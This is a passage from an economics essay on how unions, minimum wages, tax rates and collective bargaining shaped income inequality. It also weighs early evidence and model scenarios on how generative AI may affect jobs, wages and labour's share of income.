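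The model's weak point is demand, which cannot be observed. Autor and colleagues infer it from pay and supply, so anything else that changes relative pay looks like a change in demand. If a union wins a rise for factory workers, for example, the formula shows a fall in employers' demand for graduates. Graduates' relative pay ended the 1940s about 13 per cent lower than the model predicts, which Autor and colleagues put down to strong unions, scarce labour and government pressure on wages. Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* (2020) objects that the whole framework overlooks such institutions and the relative power of workers and employers.

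In the computer age, firms in many industries hired more graduates even as graduates became more expensive. They would hardly have done so unless they had more use for graduates, and union decline alone would not have made them do it.

Rising returns to education account for about 75 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 but only 38 per cent between 2000 and 2017. Katz, in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, extends the second period to 2023 and gets 33 per cent. Most of the recent widening is among graduates, and sending more people to college would not obviously reduce it. Schooling also mainly affects the gaps between workers and has much less effect on how income is divided between workers and owners.

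### Unions, 1935 to 1947

In 1935 the Wagner Act gave most American private-sector workers a legal right to organise, and the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1937. During the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. These two episodes produced almost all of the growth in American union membership.

The official population survey did not record union membership before 1973. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, which had recorded since the 1930s whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Across some 980,000 responses, union households had incomes 10 to 20 per cent higher than similar non-union households. The advantage was largest for people with little schooling, and for most of the period it was larger for non-white families.

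Estimates of how much this reduced inequality depend on the method. Farber and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all the income.

| Method | Share of the 1936–68 fall in inequality due to unions | Share of the 1968–2014 rise due to their decline |
|---|---|---|
| Removing union members' extra income | 24% | 10% |
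| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |
| National figures over time | 35% | 21% |

The national figures probably overstate the effect, since many other things changed along with union membership. The first row may understate it, because unions can also raise the pay of non-members, for instance when an employer pays more to keep a union out. In one of the study's calculations, a ten-point rise in membership lowers the Gini coefficient by about 0.03, of which only about 0.005 comes through members' own incomes.

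Union membership may have grown where inequality was falling for other reasons, so Farber and colleagues compared states by how many members unions gained through Wagner Act procedures in 1935–38 and by how many defence contracts the states received in 1940–45. Union membership grew more in states with more of either, and income then became more equal there. They estimate that a ten-point rise in membership cut the top tenth's share of income by 6.2 points and raised labour's share by 3.3 points.

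War production could have reduced inequality without unions, by creating well-paid factory jobs. During the Korean War, largely the same states received defence contracts, but the government no longer asked contractors to accept unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed more in those states than elsewhere, which is the study's strongest argument against this explanation.

The basic comparison covers only 47 states, and the Wagner Act episode on its own does not give a clear result. The 6.2-point effect also looks too large to apply everywhere. At that rate, the rise of about 12 points in union membership between 1936 and 1968 would imply a fall of over 7 points in the top tenth's share, more than half of the total decline. The unions of those years organised General Motors, Ford and US Steel, and winning a contract there probably changed more than winning one at a small firm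 would today.

### Wage controls, minimum wages and taxes

The War Labor Board also controlled wages. It limited general pay rises but let employers raise the lowest wages more easily, which almost necessarily narrowed pay gaps. These controls fit the timing of the sudden wartime fall in inequality better than any other explanation does. But controls alone cannot explain why the gaps stayed narrow for about thirty years after they were lifted.

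The United States introduced a national minimum wage in 1938. According to Baker's *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026), it rose roughly in step with productivity until 1968, and if it had kept pace since, it would now be close to $28 an hour, which is more than the median worker earns. The 1968 minimum was only a little over half the median wage, so past experience is little guide to how a $28 minimum would affect jobs.

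In 1967 the US government extended the minimum wage to farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services, which employed nearly a third of black workers. In *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (2021), Ellora Derenoncourt and Claire Montialoux compared these industries with those already covered. They found that earnings rose sharply in the newly covered industries, about twice as much for black workers as for white ones, with no overall loss of jobs. They estimate that the change explains more than a fifth of the narrowing of the racial earnings gap in those years. In *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality over Three Decades* (2016), David Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith find that the later fall in the minimum wage's real value widened wage gaps in the bottom half of the distribution by substantially less than earlier studies had estimated.

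High taxes on top incomes can reduce pay before tax as well as after it. The top American rate was 91 per cent for most of the 1950s, 70 per cent in the 1970s and 28 per cent by 1988. An executive who negotiates another $100,000 keeps $9,000 at the 91 per cent rate and $72,000 at the 28 per cent rate, so lower rates give executives more reason to bargain for higher pay. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva showed in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2014) that the rich countries that cut top rates most also had the largest increases in the top 1 per cent's share of pre-tax income, but did not grow noticeably faster. This is a correlation among a few countries. Governments that cut top taxes often weakened unions in the same years, and lower rates also encourage rich people to declare income they had previously kept inside companies.

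Public power determined who could use electricity at all. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 made the federal program of loans for rural power lines permanent. Farmers' co-operatives borrowed the money at low interest, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity. Private companies would have reached some of these farms eventually. Much of the gain went to landowners.

### The same computers under different bargaining systems

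Computers spread through all the rich countries, but pay gaps widened more in some than in others. In the United States the top 1 per cent's share of income roughly doubled between 1980 and 2016, while the *World Inequality Report 2018* shows it rising only from about 10 to 12 per cent in western Europe. Auten and Splinter's lower estimates for the United States would shrink the difference.

Differences in how workers bargain may help explain why some countries shared the gains more equally than others. In the United States, unions must win recognition one workplace at a time. In France, fewer than 11 per cent of workers belong to a union, but the government extends agreements to whole industries, so they cover almost every worker. *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure* (Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer, 2025) puts coverage at 12 per cent in the United States and 62 per cent in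 the average country studied. Pay is more equal where agreements cover more people. Equitable Growth's *Collective bargaining as a path to more equitable wage growth* uses the same difference to explain why the median wage has fallen further behind the average in the United States than in many other rich countries.

Jäger and colleagues estimated how much collective agreements change the pay of the workers they cover, and found that this explains little of the relationship across countries between wide coverage and equal pay. The rest could come from effects on workers without an agreement, as in the American study, or from political differences that produce both. Jäger and colleagues call for better evidence on how agreements affect workers they don't cover.

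Changes within one country are more informative. Denmark moved wage bargaining from the national level towards individual firms, and pay became less equal. Portugal largely stopped extending agreements to whole industries in 2011, during its debt crisis, and a study of the change found that the extensions had narrowed pay gaps at the bottom and reduced employment. Christian Dustmann, Johannes Ludsteck and Uta Schönberg, in *Revisiting the German Wage Structure* (2009), show that pay gaps in West Germany widened at the top in the 1980s, much as in the United States, but at the bottom only in the 1990s, when collective agreements covered fewer and fewer workers. They attribute the change at the top to technology and the change at the bottom largely to institutions and a larger supply of low-skilled workers. This seems more convincing than either explanation alone.

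Protecting the wages of low-paid workers could have reduced their employment. David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux tested this in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment* (1999). In the 1980s the relative pay of less-skilled workers fell in the United States, fell less in Canada and hardly fell in France, yet these workers did not lose jobs faster in France than in the other two countries. The Portuguese result suggests that protecting pay can reduce employment, so the effect probably depends on how high the agreed wages are.

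Europe may also have gained less from computers. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), found that after 1995 growth in output per hour rose from 1.2 to 2.3 per cent a year in the United States and fell from 2.4 to 1.5 per cent in western Europe. They attribute the gap mostly to services such as retail and finance. If strong worker protection slowed the reorganisation of those industries, Europe gave up some growth in return for part of its equality, but other rules on shops and land could have had the same effect.

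### Power, skills or the direction of technology

Economists who accept most of these facts still disagree about the main cause. The Economic Policy Institute blames policy far more than technology, and repeats this view in its discussion of AI (EPI, 2026). Bivens and Zipperer (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*.

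They say the dispute depends on how much power employers have over pay. Suppose a worker adds $30 an hour to a firm's revenue. If employers compete fully, they already pay $30, and a union that demands $33 causes job losses. If the nearest similar job is an hour's drive away, the firm may pay only $20, and a union can win $28 while the worker is still profitable to employ. When employers compete fully, only technology and the supply of skills can widen pay gaps much. When employers have power over pay, a weaker union or a lower minimum wage can also widen them.

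They argue from history that rapid technological progress has not usually coincided with rising inequality. Typical pay rose quickly in the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth surged, and they credit low unemployment for the pay gains. Baker makes the same point about 1947–73, when about a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions. Like the test by Stansbury and Summers, this argument does not account for automation that saves little money.

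Canada is central to Baker's case. It has a similar economy, yet its unions shrank much less, so he blames the American decline on American law, above all the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. That act allowed states to ban contracts that require everyone a union represents to pay it a fee. Two findings weaken his argument. Farber and colleagues tried using these state bans to measure the effect of unions but found that the bans had no robust effect on membership. Greenspon and colleagues found that typical pay fell well behind productivity in Canada too, so stronger unions did not prevent the gap. Canadian private-sector unions have also shrunk, which complicates the comparison for both sides.

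Baker also proposes shorter working hours, since 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week provide the same total hours of work as 300 million at 20. The arithmetic is right, but a person who works half the hours at the same hourly pay earns half as much, so shorter hours spread the gains only if hourly pay also rises.

The skills explanation does not require employers to have power over pay. Katz (2025) argues in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that electricity and computers have often favoured better-educated workers. But by the formula's figures, demand for graduates grew more slowly in 1914–39, when factories electrified, than in any later period. In the Swedish parishes that got electricity, low earners also gained most.

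The Swedish result is also hard to reconcile with Bivens and Zipperer's view that technology is largely neutral and that power determines who benefits, because the gains appeared even where unions were weak by Swedish standards.

Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation fits Sweden better. They think the important choice comes earlier, when firms and inventors decide whether machines will replace workers or give them new tasks. Bargaining power and the supply of labour can both influence that choice. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu, in *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), studied counties on the Mississippi that lost many black farm workers after the flood of 1927. Landowners there bought more machinery than those in similar counties that had not flooded. This supports the idea that technology responds to the cost of labour. It also suggests a risk that employers who must pay more may look for machines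 that need fewer people.

These explanations overlap, so their shares cannot be added up. Autor and colleagues attribute the whole change in the college premium after 1979 to supply and demand. In one of Farber and colleagues' calculations, the decline of unions accounts for about 80 per cent of the premium's rise between 1968 and 2014. Each calculation leaves out most of what the other measures. When Farber and colleagues put union membership and the supply of graduates into the same equation, both mattered.

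### Ranking the institutions

The ranking below orders institutions by the strength of the evidence that they changed the division of income, not by the size of their effects. The 1967 minimum wage has the clearest evidence but reached only some low-paid industries, while schooling affected almost every American worker.

| Rank | Institution | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extension of the US minimum wage, 1967 | Newly covered industries compared with others | Affects only low pay |
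| 2 | US unions, 1935–47 | Several methods agree; the Korean War test | Few states; unusual period |
| 3 | Bargaining across whole industries | Changes within Denmark and Portugal | Effects on other workers unknown |
| 4 | US schooling | Fits a century of pay data | Demand is inferred, not observed |
| 5 | End of criminal penalties for British workers, 1875 | Counties with many and few prosecutions | One study; other reforms at the same time |
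| 6 | US rural power lines | Counties connected early and late | Much of the gain went to landowners |
| 7 | US wartime wage controls | Exact timing | Cannot explain why the effect lasted |
| 8 | Top tax rates | Comparison of rich countries | Other policies changed with them |
| 9 | British Combination Acts, Factory Acts, votes and state schools | Order of events | Small measured effects, or wrong dates for the 1840s |

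## Early evidence on AI and how far the past is a guide

Generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years is short compared with the decades that steam, electricity and computing took, but statisticians already publish figures on AI for most of the measures historians use for the older technologies.

### How fast AI has spread

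Generative AI reached majority adoption within three years of its release, faster than personal computers or the internet, according to Stanford University figures quoted in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*. The same paper cites an estimate by the economists Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. The stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 per cent a year in 1974–90.

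Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. About 17 to 20 per cent of American firms used it between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (方, 2026, *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*). That is still fast compared with electrification, since electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory drive power in 1900, eighteen years after Edison's power station opened. But the two figures measure different things, because a firm counts as an AI user even if only one department uses a chatbot, while the figure for motors is a share of horsepower.

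How long AI has had to raise national productivity also depends on the start date. It has had fourteen years if we count from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

AI use varies with education and between countries. The Fed governor Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43 per cent of American workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 per cent of those with a high-school education or less. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1 per cent in poorer ones used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Use in poorer countries was about 57 per cent of that in richer ones, close to Comin and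 Mestieri's 55 per cent for personal computers, although they grouped countries differently and measured how heavily each one used a technology.

### Productivity, pay and profits

In the table below, the productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and the pay figures from Nordqvist (2026), *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*. The older labour shares come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and the profit figures from Baker (2026), *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*.

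| United States | Latest | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Up 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | About 3% a year in 1995–2004, 1.5% a year in 2004–12 |
| Average real hourly pay and benefits | Down 0.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 | – |
| Labour share of business output | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 | 66.2% in late 1960, mostly 54–57% since 2010 |
| After-tax profits as a share of GDP | 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026 | 5.8% in 2000, 10.7% in late 2024 |

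Productivity is growing faster than in the slow years after 2004 but more slowly than in the computing surge. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes most of the recent gains to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Quarterly figures are too erratic to settle the matter. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 per cent in the third (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

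Much of the investment in AI has not yet added to output. By the summer of 2026 the United States was importing large computers, mostly AI servers, at a net rate of $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. An imported server counts as investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so the server adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it.

Hourly pay rose by 3.7 per cent before inflation, but oil prices pushed up the cost of living, much as expensive food did in Britain during the French wars.

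AI can't explain most of the fall in labour's share, which had already reached the mid-fifties years before ChatGPT. AI could have contributed at most a percentage point or two since 2022, and profits also rose in industries that have little to do with it. According to Baker's figures, between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026 profits rose by 303 per cent in computers and electronics, 270 per cent in the information industry and 590 per cent in fossil fuels. National output rose by 53.5 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

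### Jobs that AI can do

Global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

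Experiments with AI give a reason to expect fewer jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. If customers do not call more often, a firm needs about 13 per cent fewer agents. Concrete makers cut jobs in the 1930s for the same reason, because concrete became cheaper but sales did not rise enough to keep all the workers employed.

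The evidence from the Philippines seems to point the other way. Fortune reports that call-centre employment there nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, and that unemployment fell from 9 to about 5 per cent between 2021 and July 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that if AI were displacing office workers at scale, the losses would appear first in the Philippines and India. But unemployment in 2021 was high because of the pandemic, so some fall was likely anyway. A firm can also move call-centre work from the United States to the Philippines while employing fewer people overall, so both sets of figures may be right.

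方 reports that American employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026, including only 1,265 in October. Employers gave these reasons themselves, and some may have cited AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Even if AI caused all 121,401 cuts, they would amount to fewer than one American job in a thousand.

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, while older workers' employment held up. The number of young telephone operators also collapsed when cities switched to dialling, but just as many young women had jobs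 because other employers hired them. The payroll study does not establish whether the young people who missed out on jobs in exposed occupations found work elsewhere.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official pay records. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their time, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The data end in 2024, before AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own became common. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve's Barr still saw "relatively little displacement", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

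### The reassuring reading

*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (Atkinson, 2025), written for the think tank ITIF, makes the optimists' historical case. Atkinson argues that Britain had little extra output to share between 1770 and 1830 because output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year, and that war debts and bad harvests also held living standards down. He adds that owners could not keep the savings from labour-saving machines for long, because they had to cut prices once rivals bought the machines too. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the broader argument that technology has made lives better.

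Crafts's revised figures support Atkinson on the main point. Labour's share of income in 1860 was close to its 1770 level, so the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for a collapse in that share. Optimists can add that pay rose broadly in most periods of fast productivity growth, including in Britain after 1830, in America in the 1920s and in the late 1990s.

This is a good argument against people who cite Engels' pause as proof that owners will take everything. But it depends on showing that early machines had little effect on the whole economy, so it gives little guidance about a technology that has a large one. It also doesn't address the losses of workers such as handloom weavers, which barely register in a national share. Atkinson also treats the name "Engels' pause" as a reason for suspicion, although Allen coined it, not Engels.

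### The warning reading

Acemoglu and Johnson draw the opposite lesson from the same decades. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of British GDP in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813, yet hand weavers' real pay fell to about a quarter of its peak, according to MIT's summary of their work, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). They expect AI to raise pay widely only if it creates new tasks for people and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Bivens and Zipperer think the outcome depends almost entirely on workers' power.

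The summary attributes the weavers' collapse between 1800 and 1820 to the power loom, but overcrowding in the trade probably did much of the early damage. This overcrowding makes the parallel with AI stronger, because a firm can copy an AI system far more easily than it can train a weaver.

The warning is based on one trade in one country, and later cohorts did gain. Its defenders reply that American pay has grown more slowly than productivity since the 1970s, so workers are in a weaker position as AI arrives than they were in 1948.

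### Where AI differs from the older technologies

#### Speed

AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own, so its productivity lag could be much shorter than steam's 80 years. The gains would then come sooner, but displaced workers would have less time to adjust. In an occupation of 100 workers whose ages are evenly spread and who each work for 40 years, an average of 2.5 retire every year. If employers need 2 per cent fewer workers a year, nobody has to lose a job. If they need only half as many workers after five years, retirement covers about 12 of the 50 lost jobs and the other 38 workers must find other work.

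So far the pace is close to the gentle case. Call centre employment has fallen by about 2 per cent a year, and staff turnover is high enough that employers could make these cuts without dismissals.

#### Breadth of tasks

Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle and water power, and computers replaced routine calculation. People could move to work that these machines could not do. Jackson and Kanik list customer service, routine coding, legal clerking, data analysis and translation among the jobs that AI can now replace, and Barr notes that better-paid workers are more exposed to AI. Many people leaving call centres are therefore moving into jobs that AI may take next. Lancashire weavers had a similar problem after spinning was mechanised.

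Most of the jobs exposed to AI consist of work on a screen, and AI does not yet cook, nurse or lay bricks on any scale. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the pay of workers whose jobs AI can't do keeps up with GDP, so how widely the gains are shared depends heavily on how long those jobs remain beyond AI's abilities.

#### New tasks

About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and three co-authors. This is the best historical reason to expect new kinds of work. Barr's newer example is an estimate, from a LinkedIn post, that 12 million Americans earn a full-time living as social media influencers. That would be about one worker in thirteen, which is hard to believe.

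In the past, a new occupation needed people at least until someone designed a machine for it, because machines could do only what engineers had built them for. If an AI system could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, new kinds of work would raise output without creating many jobs.

Horses are the usual example of labor replaced by machines. Railways increased the demand for horses, because passengers and freight had to get to the station. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but cars and tractors then took over the remaining work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote, and many customers will pay for a human nurse, teacher or musician even if a machine is as good.

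#### Who owns the capital

The poorer half of American households own less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth and the top tenth own 59 per cent, according to Barr. Ownership was also very unequal in 1800, but that mattered less because mill owners needed workers, and competition for them eventually gave workers part of the gain. If owners need fewer workers, less of the gain will reach workers this way.

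Much depends on competition between AI companies. In Barr's hopeful scenario, AI becomes a cheap commodity that every small business can use. In the bleaker one, a few firms dominate because scale is an advantage in AI and AI systems help to build better AI systems. Barr said in November that competition had so far kept access fairly broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI than competing suppliers would, so other firms use less of it and fewer workers lose their old jobs. Pay gaps between workers are smaller than under competition, but so is total output. Early on, a tax on the monopolist's profits would not be enough by itself to compensate the workers whom AI replaces, but later the profits are large enough.

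### When machines can do every task

Korinek, of the University of Virginia, argues that AI could reverse the Industrial Revolution's effect on labour. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and population grew whenever food allowed, which kept wages low. Then machines multiplied faster than people, and labour became the scarce input. If AI can do whatever a worker does, firms could build more of it instead of hiring, and labour would no longer be scarce.

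The task model shows how this would affect wages. In the earlier economy, each worker has ten machines, and each machine can do as much of a task as one person. Machines do half the tasks, output per worker is 6.32 and the wage is 3.16. The table gives the wage, with output per worker in brackets, if machines become able to do more tasks, for three amounts of capital.

| Machines per worker | Machines can do half the tasks | Nine-tenths | All |
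|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 (6.3) | 1.10 (11.0) | 1.00 (11) |
| 20 | 4.47 (8.9) | 2.05 (20.5) | 1.00 (21) |
| 40 | 6.32 (12.6) | 3.83 (38.3) | 1.00 (41) |

While people still do some tasks, the wage depends on how quickly investment adds machines compared with how quickly automation spreads to new tasks. If machines become able to do nine-tenths of the tasks and nobody builds more of them, the wage falls by almost two-thirds. It returns to its original level of 3.16 once there are about 32 machines per worker. That takes 59 years if capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year and 12 years if it grows by 10 per cent. Allen also attributes the end of Engels' pause to growth in capital.

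Wages no longer recover when machines can do everything. An extra machine no longer needs a worker beside it, so more investment does not raise the wage. Workers compete directly with machines and earn what one machine earns, which is 1.00 in this example however many machines there are. The wage does not fall to zero, because firms hire people again once they cost no more than machines. In this economy everyone has a job and people keep a comparative advantage in something, as economists sometimes say in reply to fears of mass unemployment, but that advantage does not protect their pay.

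Income from ownership can make up for the lost wages. The next table assumes that each group keeps its present share of American wealth and that wealth consists entirely of machines.

| Income per person | Before: half the tasks, 10 machines per worker | All tasks, 20 machines | All tasks, 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who owns no machines | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average in the poorer half (3% of machines) | 3.35 | 2.20 | 3.40 |
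| Average in the top tenth (59% of machines) | 21.8 | 119 | 237 |
| Everyone, if all owned equal shares | 6.32 | 21 | 41 |

With 40 machines per worker, the economy produces six and a half times as much as before, and the average person in the poorer half is about 1 per cent better off. With 20 machines per worker, that person is a third worse off. Fast investment helps only people who own something. If ownership were equal, everyone would be much richer even though the wage had fallen by two-thirds.

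The example leaves out several things that could change the wage. If land or energy is scarce, the growing number of machines raises its price and wages fall below 1.00. If buyers insist on people for some tasks, the economy stays in one of the first two columns and investment keeps raising pay. Korinek and Donghyun Suh model both possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They find that wages can rise for ever if automation is slow enough and there is always harder work for people to do, but collapse if AI reaches AGI, meaning it can do every task people can.

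Restrepo reaches a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). As computing power grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages could still be comfortable if doing that work takes a lot of expensive computing.

Other models give more hopeful results because they assume that AI cannot do everything. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI lowers wages only if firms can replace labour with it much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from decades when no machine could do most of what a worker did, so they cannot rule out the case in the last column of the table.

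### Data from 2027 to 2030

The three readings make different predictions only if AI raises productivity noticeably. If productivity keeps growing at about 2 per cent a year, the data will not show which is right.

| Data for 2027–30 | History reassures | History warns | History may not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical real pay | Rises nearly as fast as productivity | Rises much more slowly | Falls while productivity grows quickly |
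| Differences between countries | Small | Pay keeps up better where unions and wage agreements are strong | Pay falls behind everywhere |
| Pay in industries that invest most in AI | Rises from the start | Stagnates, then recovers as investment catches up | Falls further as investment grows |
| People who lose jobs to AI | Most regain their old pay | Older workers do not, newcomers find other work | Neither group recovers |
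| New occupations | Many, and people keep them | Too few to replace the lost jobs | AI soon does the new work too |

Pay in industries that invest heavily in AI is the best evidence for telling the last two readings apart, because in the model more capital raises wages until machines can do every task. Researchers would need to compare whole labour markets as well as firms, since a firm that uses AI can pay more by taking business from its neighbours.

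The headline gap between pay and productivity is a weaker test. American productivity has grown 1.1 percentage points a year faster than typical pay since late 2019, mostly for reasons other than AI. If that continued for another four years, pay would fall about 4 per cent further behind, but this would only extend an old trend. A gap of 3 points a year, or about 13 per cent over four years, would be much harder to explain without AI, unless there was a recession or another jump in oil prices in the same years.

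Tracing displaced workers would be more informative, and researchers could do it without waiting for a national boom. They can use payroll and tax records to follow a call-centre agent from one job to the next, which nobody could do for the weavers. Five years of such records would be enough to compare today's displaced workers with the telephone operators, who were still worse off after ten years.
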